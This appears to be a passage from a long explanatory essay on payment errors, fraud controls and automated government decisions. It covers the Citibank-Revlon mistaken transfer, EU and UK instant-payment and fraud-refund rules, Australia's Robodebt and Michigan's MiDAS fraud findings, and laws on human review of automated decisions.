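New York law normally requires people to return money they receive by mistake. Under an exception called "discharge for value", a creditor may keep a mistaken payment that pays off a debt if it had no notice of the mistake. In February 2021 Furman ruled that the exception protected the lenders. The amounts matched Revlon's debts to the cent, and he accepted that the lenders had believed the money was a real repayment until Citibank wrote to them.

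In September 2022 the appeal court vacated his judgment for two reasons. The exception did not apply because the loan was not due for another three years. The lenders also had notice of the mistake, because a repayment made so little sense. Revlon seemed deeply insolvent, and investors were trading its loan at 20% to 30% of face value. The loan agreement required Revlon to give written notice before repaying early, and the lenders had received none. Most of the managers who kept the money had just authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. Their lawyers filed it about twenty hours after the wires arrived.

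Citibank therefore waited almost 25 months for a ruling in its favor. It might have lost if it had made the same mistake on the day the loan fell due, because New York's highest court had earlier let a lender keep a mistaken repayment of a debt that was already due.

Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021) reports that Furman also suggested an inexpensive precaution. If banks always sent a notice a certain time before each payment, a recipient who got money without one would know that something was wrong. The notice would also give the recipient a separate record to compare with the payment. Notices would not undo a mistaken transfer, but they would make it hard for the recipient to claim ignorance. They would work only if banks hardly ever forgot to send them, since otherwise a missing notice would mean little.

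Lake reports that the episode also led to a $400 million fine from a US bank regulator. According to American Banker, Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and cited it as a reason to automate manual work. Automation would have removed the need to fill in the boxes by hand, but a program built by people who shared the three reviewers' belief would have made the same mistake on every such loan.

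### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, trace the error to a payment hold. In mid-March, a sanctions check had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

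A second official checked the entry and also missed the error. The entry was then held until the start of business the next day, and apparently nobody looked at it overnight. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed that the bank's account balances were wrong. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

As with Revlon, the people who approved the entry missed the mistake, and someone who looked at the accounts afterwards found it. But this time the money had not left the bank. Citigroup says the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, so it could correct its books without anyone else's permission. It also says other controls would have stopped the money from going out, which is easy to believe because the sum was more than 500 times the bank's market value.

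A smaller mistake might have been more dangerous. If the employee had left two extra zeros instead of 15, the customer would have received $28,000. That amount might not have made the bank's balances look odd, and other controls might have let it through.

Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin describe. In each case, the bank processed the wrong amount but got the money back. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so outsiders cannot tell whether Citigroup has more of them than its competitors.

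### Ten seconds in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks to offer instant transfers in euros at any time. The recipient's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, and must confirm that it has done so. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must return the money to the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to receive instant payments since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Banks in other member states have until January 2027 to start receiving them and July 2027 to start sending them. Banks may not charge more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one of the same type, so payers have no financial reason to choose the slower kind.

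No bank employee can review a payment in ten seconds. The regulation requires the main check before that period starts. When the payer enters a name and an account number, her bank must ask the recipient's bank whether they match, and tell her the result before she can authorise the payment. If they nearly match, the bank shows her the account holder's actual name. If they don't match, it warns her that the money may go to somebody else. She can take as long as she likes to think about the warning, since the ten seconds begin only when she places the order.

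The bank must let the payer go ahead even if the names do not match. It is not liable for a payment to the wrong account if it checked the names properly, but it must refund the payer if its failure to do so caused the mistake.

The check catches a mistyped account number and a fraudster who sends a builder's invoice with his own account number on it. It does not catch a fraudster who opens an account in the name of his fake investment company, because the name and number match. The payer might even take the match as a sign that the company is honest.

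Businesses can switch the check off when they send many payments as a package. This saves work on a payroll with thousands of familiar names, but it removes the warning from packages of supplier payments. In the UK, 68% of the losses from invoice scams in 2025 came from business accounts, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), though the report does not show how many of those payments were sent in packages.

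The European Union moved sanctions checks out of the instant payment process. Banks used to compare the payer and recipient of each transfer with lists of people whose assets are frozen. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which involved nobody on a list. Staff had time to investigate a slow payment but not an instant one, so banks rejected instant payments that were flagged. Banks must now compare all their customers with the EU's lists at least once a day and whenever the lists change, and may not repeat that comparison during an instant payment. This works for sanctions because a bank can establish in advance who its customers are, but it cannot know in advance whether a customer will be tricked into sending money.

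### Payments that victims make themselves

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The name on the account, the password and the device may all be correct, so the payment passes many of the checks a bank uses to detect a stolen account.

The UK has unusually detailed figures on this. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, collects them from its members.

| Year | Cases | Lost | Returned to victims | Share returned |
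|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154,614 | £420.7m | £174.7m | 42% |
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583.2m | £257.7m | 44% |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485.2m | £285.6m | 59% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £459.7m | £287.3m | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484.0m | £271.7m | 56% |
| 2025 | 248,070 | £576.4m | £354.3m | 61% |

Losses rose 19% in 2025, but the amount victims did not get back rose only from £212 million to £222 million, because banks returned more. The returned sum combines refunds, which the victim's bank pays out of its own money, with recoveries from the account that received the payment. A recovery reverses the payment, while a refund leaves the criminal with the money and passes the loss to the banks. The published figure does not separate the two, so it does not show how often banks recover the money before it leaves the receiving account.

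Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most individuals, small businesses and charities that fall for such a fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The UK is still the only country with this duty, according to Reuters reporter Seers.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) says that in the 18 months to 31 March 2026, firms closed 82% of claims within five working days and refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that the rules cover. This refund rate is higher than the one in the table because the rules leave out international payments, larger businesses and some other cases. Firms refunded £249.6 million in the latest 12 months, which at 88% implies losses of about £284 million, roughly half the total UK Finance counted in 2025.

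One objection to refunds is that people who expect them may take less care. The PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. But that low rate could also mean that firms rarely try to prove carelessness.

An independent review for the regulator found net benefits in the first year, including lower fraud losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the fall at £73 million. This fall may be consistent with the 19% rise because the two figures cover different payments and periods. UK Finance also counts a fraud when a bank confirms it, so some of the 2025 losses come from investment scams that began years earlier.

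### Speed or better deception

In 2008, British banks launched Faster Payments, which usually delivers money within seconds. Transfers were therefore about as fast in 2020 as in 2025, so greater speed cannot explain much of the increase in fraud between those years.

The two kinds of fraud also moved in opposite directions. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as her solicitor, but a criminal diverts the money. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes where she intends, but the seller, investment or romance is fake.

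| Losses | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £220m | £160m | £139m | −37% |
| Malicious payee | £201m | £324m | £437m | +118% |

Both kinds of fraud mostly use the same payment systems at the same speed. If speed were driving losses up, redirection losses should have risen too. The largest British banks introduced a payee-name check in 2020, which can catch redirection but not a fake investment whose account name is correct. The losses in the table are what one would expect if the check works, but they don't prove that it does. Criminals may have changed methods for other reasons, and some of the £437 million was probably stolen by people who would otherwise have sent false invoices.

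Fraud in which a criminal breaks into the victim's online, telephone or mobile banking supports the same conclusion. Losses fell 27% in 2025 to £104.4 million, the lowest since 2014, and banks stopped 70p of every £1 criminals tried to take. Banks had apparently become better at telling intruders from customers, while transfers had not become slower. Better detection of intruders does not help when customers make the payment themselves.

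BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection and wrote a foreword to the report, say criminals use AI to make their impersonations more convincing. BioCatch's data from nine UK financial institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, but this figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

Settlement speed still matters once the victim realises what has happened. A woman who has moved her savings to a "safe account" on the advice of a fake police officer may ring her bank an hour later, and the bank could cancel the payment if it were still waiting. But a buyer usually discovers a purchase scam when the parcel fails to arrive, perhaps a week later, and an investor may take years. The average romance scam involved 9.7 payments, so the victim kept believing the story long after the first payment had settled.

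A one-day delay on every transfer would therefore have limited effect if banks did nothing with the day. Even if it had stopped every redirection scam in 2025, 76% of the losses would have remained. To prevent the rest, someone would have to use the delay to discover the scam and convince the victim that it was one.

### Delaying only some payments

Several countries have kept instant payment for most transfers but slowed down those that look risky. In the UK, a payment normally has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next working day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank wait until the end of the fourth working day after it receives the order. The bank can do this only if, by the end of the next working day, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must tell the customer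 about the delay, normally with its reasons, and cover any resulting interest or charges. Banks that have to refund fraud victims have a strong reason to use this power.

Brazil's central bank opened Pix, its instant payment system, in November 2020. Robbers soon began to kidnap people and force them to transfer money from their phones. Since October 2021, a default limit of 1,000 reais has applied to individuals' transfers at night, generally between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. A customer can lower her limits immediately but has to wait at least 24 hours for an increase, so a robber would have to hold her that long to use a higher limit.

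European customers can also ask for a limit on instant transfers, and they can change it immediately before they pay. This helps someone who has to pay for a car on a Saturday, but it means the limit offers little protection against a phone scammer who tells the victim to raise it first.

Brazil also has a procedure for returning stolen money, the Special Return Mechanism, which dates from November 2021. A victim has 80 days to report a fraud. The victim's bank alerts the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account while the two banks examine the case. Fraudsters often emptied the first account within minutes, leaving nothing to freeze. Since February 2026, banks have also had to trace stolen money into later accounts. Tracing makes recovery more likely, but each transfer takes only seconds, and some of the money leaves the system as cash or cryptocurrency.

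Since October 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have applied a rule to accounts holding at least S$50,000. If transfers within 24 hours would drain more than half the balance, the bank holds the payment for 24 hours or rejects it. The rule targets the loss of a person's savings and leaves everyday payments alone. In February 2026, the Reserve Bank of India said it would consult on delaying when some digital payments are credited and on extra checks for groups such as older people.

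### What it costs to hold honest payments

Fraud is rare among payments, so even accurate software will hold mostly legitimate ones. Faster Payments carries more than five billion payments a year, and UK Finance counted 519,433 fraudulent authorised payments in 2025, or very roughly one in 10,000. The fraudulent payments averaged £1,110.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 70% of the fraudulent ones and 0.5% of the honest ones, so the bank holds 70 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones, or about 71 honest payments for each fraudulent one. An employee paid £25 an hour spends ten minutes on the phone with each customer. Half of the fraud victims believe the employee and cancel, and the rest insist on paying.

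The bank could instead screen only payments to recipients the customer has never paid before. Suppose these make up 5% of payments but include 90% of the frauds. Legitimate payments to new recipients look more suspicious than a monthly rent payment, so the software now flags 5% of them.

| | All payments | New recipients only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments screened | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraudulent payments held | 70 | 63 |
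| Honest payments held | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Losses prevented | £38,850 | £34,965 |
| Cost of staff | £21,125 | £10,679 |
| Left over per honest payment held | £3.55 | £9.71 |

The last row shows how much a delay may cost the average honest customer before the holds do more harm than good. Most people would lose less than £3.55 if a transfer to a friend arrived tomorrow, but someone who misses the completion of a house purchase could lose hundreds of pounds. The second arrangement prevents nearly as much fraud and leaves half as many honest customers waiting.

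The result depends heavily on how many victims change their minds. If only a quarter did, the first arrangement would prevent losses of £19,425, less than the staff cost, while the second would still prevent £17,483 at a cost of £10,679. Banks may also do better by concentrating on large payments. The average payment in an investment scam in 2025 was about £3,870, compared with £450 in a purchase scam. But a victim who has watched a fake investment grow on a website for months may be the hardest to persuade.

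There is little evidence on how well real holds work. The PSR's regular figures cover claims and refunds, but not how many payments banks delayed, released or cancelled. The closest substitute is data from the Banking Protocol, under which British branch staff call the police if they suspect a scam. According to UK Finance, the protocol led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million of theft, or about £4,900 per call.

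In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. An employee rang the police, who arrested the two roofers. The employee could see the customers and question them, which a bank cannot easily do when someone makes a transfer on a phone at midnight. The total for the scheme also assumes that the victims would otherwise have lost the money, and it does not count customers whose legitimate payments were delayed by staff.

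A bank could measure the effect of its holds by experimenting on payments that its software rates as only mildly suspicious. It would randomly assign some customers to see a warning and others to wait a day and take a phone call. After several months, it could compare how much each group lost to fraud and how many legitimate payments arrived late. It would have to leave the most suspicious payments out of the experiment and hold them all.

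## Welfare debts raised without a human check

A government can cancel a welfare debt years after it sends the bill, whereas nobody can call back an instant payment. Australia's welfare agency eventually cancelled the debts of hundreds of thousands of people it had charged under a scheme known as Robodebt. Until then, many could do little because the agency expected them to prove they did not owe the money. Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake at about the same time.

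The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced the Australian scheme from its first pilots in 2015 to its end. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's report.

### A yearly total and a fortnightly benefit

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who loses a job in December can get help in January, even if they earned well before that. Recipients declare their earnings to the welfare agency each fortnight, but employers report to the tax office only a total for a longer period, which may be the whole financial year from July to June.

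Robodebt was a form of reconciliation that compared a person's yearly income total with their fortnightly declarations. These records can differ even if both are correct, for example because the person worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest. By contrast, when a bank and a payment system disagree about the same payment, at least one of them must be wrong. A mismatch in Robodebt could therefore show that a case was worth looking into, but not that anyone owed money.

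The software sent the recipient a request to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, gave details that did not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the software generally divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered. It then calculated the benefit due on that average income and treated anything she had been paid above that amount as a debt.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the real rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. Anna works from July to December and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims the benefit from January to June and correctly declares no earnings for that period.

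| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June | January to June, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$0 | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. With the 10% penalty that the agency could add, Anna's bill would be A$6,435, almost everything she received. Based on the same average, she could also have claimed A$50 in each fortnight she worked. If the agency credited her with that A$650, it would still charge her A$5,200 before the penalty.

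Anna might log on, see her employer's name and the A$26,000, and confirm that both are right. The agency would then use her answer to average her income. According to the Royal Commission's overview, nobody warned recipients that this would happen.

The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, so it cannot distinguish Anna from that person. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the many recipients without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have steady earnings. Averages are especially likely to be misleading for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

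### What officers had checked

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's. It used the differences to choose about 20,000 files a year in which a large overpayment seemed most likely, and a compliance officer then investigated each one.

| Step | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 a year with the largest and most suspicious differences | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with later years added |
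| Reading the file | An officer | In most cases, nobody |
| Asking the recipient | The officer contacts her to clear up the difference | A letter tells her to go online |
| Asking the employer | The officer requires details of each payment if the difference remains | The recipient has to find her own payslips |
| Averaging income | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if she supplies nothing that the agency accepts |

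The most important step lost was the officer's inquiry to the employer, because it could have produced the fortnightly figures the law required. An employer is also more likely to answer an agency with legal powers than to answer a former casual worker asking for payslips from four years ago.

The department removed the officers to save money. It expected the first 866,857 reviews to bring in A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 each. Paying an officer to read each file and write to an employer would have used up part of that. As with Cigna's refusals of cheap tests, automation made small sums worth pursuing. But the estimate was too high, because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year, and these had probably yielded most of the money.

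From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. It had tried the online system on only about 1,000 people, and had not properly evaluated the 2015 pilots or tested the screens on users. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

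The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later phases. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the press began reporting false debts.

Automation alone did not cause the errors. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, but it still relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient did not respond. It later hired many temporary staff to deal with inquiries but kept averaging incomes. A person who applies the same formula to Anna's income gets the same false debt, however long he spends on it. He can prevent the error only if he has the authority to reject the average and ask for better evidence.

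### Five years of warnings

The department had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging fits the law | The proposal to Cabinet does not mention averaging and says that no new law is necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and the Australian Council of Social Service report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
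| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises in a draft that the law does not permit averaging | Social Services neither obtains a final version nor acts on the draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot prove the debt in a pending court case | Human Services tries to end the case by recalculating the debt as zero, and seeks more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion about averaging in general | In November, the government stops raising debts on averages alone |

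Three years and two months passed between the full launch and that announcement. The first legal warning was about five years old by then.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services followed their orders in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which would have tested whether the method was lawful. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the next claimant was unlikely to learn that someone in the same position had won.

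The same thing nearly happened in the Federal Court. If the department had set the debt to zero and ended the first case, the claimant would have had what she wanted and the court would not have ruled on averaging. In the second case, the government agreed to a declaration that averaged income information could not establish a debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also failed to stop the scheme. Officials gave him a 2017 legal opinion in favour of averaging, but did not at first give him the 2014 advice against it. His April 2017 report criticised the system's technical faults but accepted that its debts were accurate given the information available. Ministers used the report to answer critics for the next two years.

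An appeal can correct a clerk's mistake on a single file, but when a formula causes the mistake, a successful appeal corrects one debt while the software produces thousands more. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agency tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions, and that the new tribunal publish significant first-level rulings on social security.

### Refunds and compensation

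In May 2020 the government announced it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averages. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It wiped out A$1.751 billion of debt, which apparently includes the refunds, so about A$1 billion had never been paid. *Accountability and justice*, a submission in favour of a Royal Commission, puts the number of people with such debts at about 433,000, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts it at more than 440,000.

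The government cancelled all of these debts without working out who had received too much, so the totals are not an error rate. Some people had been overpaid, since irregular earnings are hard to declare correctly, but an average could not show who they were or how much they owed.

The first class action settled in November 2020 and produced about A$112 million in payments in 2022. An appeal in September 2024 led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The second settlement totals A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in additional compensation plus legal and distribution costs.

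Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), group members had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to claim, so compensation also depended on people receiving a notice and answering it in time. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports about 125,000 recipients, which would make the average payment A$3,800. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the law firm Gordon Legal expects to begin payments before the end of 2026.

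SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. But most of the A$2.4 billion is cancelled and refunded debts, which the government should not have counted as income.

Refunds also came too late for some people. The Independent reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides and that victims described divorces and bankruptcies.

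### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, averaging led to accusations of fraud as well as demands for money. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its new computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases without human backup, according to Government Technology. The agency also used it to search old claims, some from 2007.

One of its methods was to spread wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns US$6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter. His employer then lays him off, and he claims unemployment benefit for the other seven. His average over the quarter is US$500 a week, so he appears to have worked during those seven weeks and concealed his wages. The US Department of Labor later told the state to stop using averages in this way.

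The state reviewed its fraud findings in several rounds. The first covered cases the computer had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives how many of these were reviewed and how many were reversed. The May 2017 figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final figures come from MIRS News Service.

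| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All cases, final count | More than 62,000 | 43,928 | About 70% |

The well-known 93% error rate applies only to the 22,427 findings in the first row. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all, and at that point nobody had rechecked the other 31,000 or so. The rate is also a share of fraud findings, so it does not show what share of all claimants MiDAS wrongly accused.

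Findings that involved a person were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often as those the computer made alone. The investigators may have prevented some errors, or the computer may have sent them stronger cases, but 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals it had counted by May 2017, so in Michigan, as in Australia, staff involvement did not protect people from a bad formula.

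A reversal does not always prove that the claimant was honest. In cases based on averaging, the reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, and many employers did not cooperate, so some people who had concealed work probably benefited. But the agency should not have accused them without those records.

Most of these people had never challenged the decision. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the 62,000 cases involved people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan thus has a reversal rate for decisions that nobody appealed, which is usually missing for health insurance. Among people who did appeal, the state auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*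 (2017). The 92% reversal rate on appeal overstated the error rate, but about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed were also wrong, so failure to appeal was not a reliable sign of guilt.

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a lawsuit over fraud decisions made by computer. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) says staff were then reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting 40,000 residents. Since August 2015, the agency had required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. By August 2017, it was refunding US$20.8 million.

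In 2015, the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed a separate lawsuit seeking damages. She later worried that people whose old claims MiDAS had reopened might have no remedy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

### Who had to find the evidence

Both agencies could still correct their mistakes years later. They needed nobody else's consent to do so, unlike a bank whose money has gone to a stranger. But people with false debts could use this time only if they knew about the debt, understood it, had proof and could find an official who would look at it.

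Many people did not know their deadline had started, so a longer one would not have helped them. Human Services wrote to former recipients at the last address on its records, or sent a message to an online account they might not have opened for years. Some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. In Michigan, the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

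Australian recipients who did get the letter had trouble disputing it. The debt notices did not explain how the amount had been calculated. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, but its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes evidence that the agency refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

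A longer deadline would have done little to prevent false debts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Suppose it writes to 700 people who owe nothing. If 40% reply and half of those find acceptable payslips, 140 clear themselves and 560 are left with a false debt. If another year allows everyone who replies to find payslips, another 140 clear themselves, but the 420 who never replied still have a false debt.

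An agency can avoid these debts by not treating a missing answer as evidence of an overpayment. Before Robodebt, an officer who could not settle a case with the recipient had to ask the employer. If the employer's records did not show an overpayment, there was no basis for a debt, whether or not the recipient had kept her payslips. Michigan's review shows the effect of moving the burden of proof from the claimant to the agency. Claimants had originally been left with a fraud finding when their employer failed to provide weekly wages. In 2017, the agency withdrew the finding in such cases because those records were still missing.

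The old procedure was expensive, and agencies have a duty to recover money paid by mistake. They can still use software to find cases worth investigating, as Human Services did before 2015, or to check fortnightly wages if employers report them. Having staff obtain the missing records costs more, but otherwise claimants have to obtain them, and they are often less able to do so.

Claimants may also have to pay before anyone considers their objections. Human Services deducted Robodebts from current benefits and could seize tax refunds. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency give people a proper opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before recovery starts, and normally suspend recovery while someone disputes a debt. In 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

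### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Robodebt was unlawful under Australia's ordinary social security law. Other countries and some American states have broader laws on automated decisions, which require a person to take part in the decision or to review it on request. These laws generally specify what the reviewer must be able to do, but rarely how much time the reviewer needs.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that European regulators require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so an agency cannot avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit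 score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 22 still allows fully automated decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or legislation authorises them. In the first two cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare agency would usually rely on legislation, which would then determine the safeguards. Article 22 sets no minimum time for a reviewer.

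In 2026 a European regulator fined Uber €825 million under Article 22. The National Law Review describes what is evidently the same case without naming the company. Software had deactivated people's accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without a human assessing the cases, and 171 people complained. The company can still appeal. Because there was no human review, the decision gives little guidance on how long or thorough a review must be.

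Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its output and override it. The article sets no minimum review time, although a person with five seconds per case could hardly do both. The Act's high-risk uses include decisions to reclaim public benefits, but the duties for these uses have been postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties might not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, because a fixed averaging formula may not count as artificial intelligence.

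The United Kingdom has moved in the other direction. Since 5 February 2026, it has permitted most significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The new provisions refer to "meaningful human involvement" but set no review time. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the draft calls on businesses to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and to be cautious about letting software make final decisions. The summary does not mention how long a reviewer should have.

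Under California's test, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, according to Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT rules under the CCPA*. None of these requirements concerns how much time the reviewer has.

Colorado's rules on automated decisions mention the time available for human review. The state's attorney general adopted them in November 2026 for a new law, and Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a hiring manager sees a candidate's score before or while making a decision, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The manager's expertise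 and authority also count, as does a decision that went against the software.

The rules still do not require employers to give reviewers enough time. An employer that cannot rebut the presumption may keep using the tool, but must explain the tool's role to rejected candidates and, in certain situations, offer them a human review. The rules also do not specify how many minutes are "reasonably necessary", though an employer could find out by planting known errors among its files.

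Colorado also makes the employer supply the proof, whereas Robodebt left this to the recipient. But a candidate has to request the human review, and she needs to understand the employer's explanation to decide whether to do so. According to Seyfarth, an August draft of the rules required information that a person could use to make that decision, rather than unexplained internal codes.

The employer must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. Someone else may have the job by the time the candidate wins. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.
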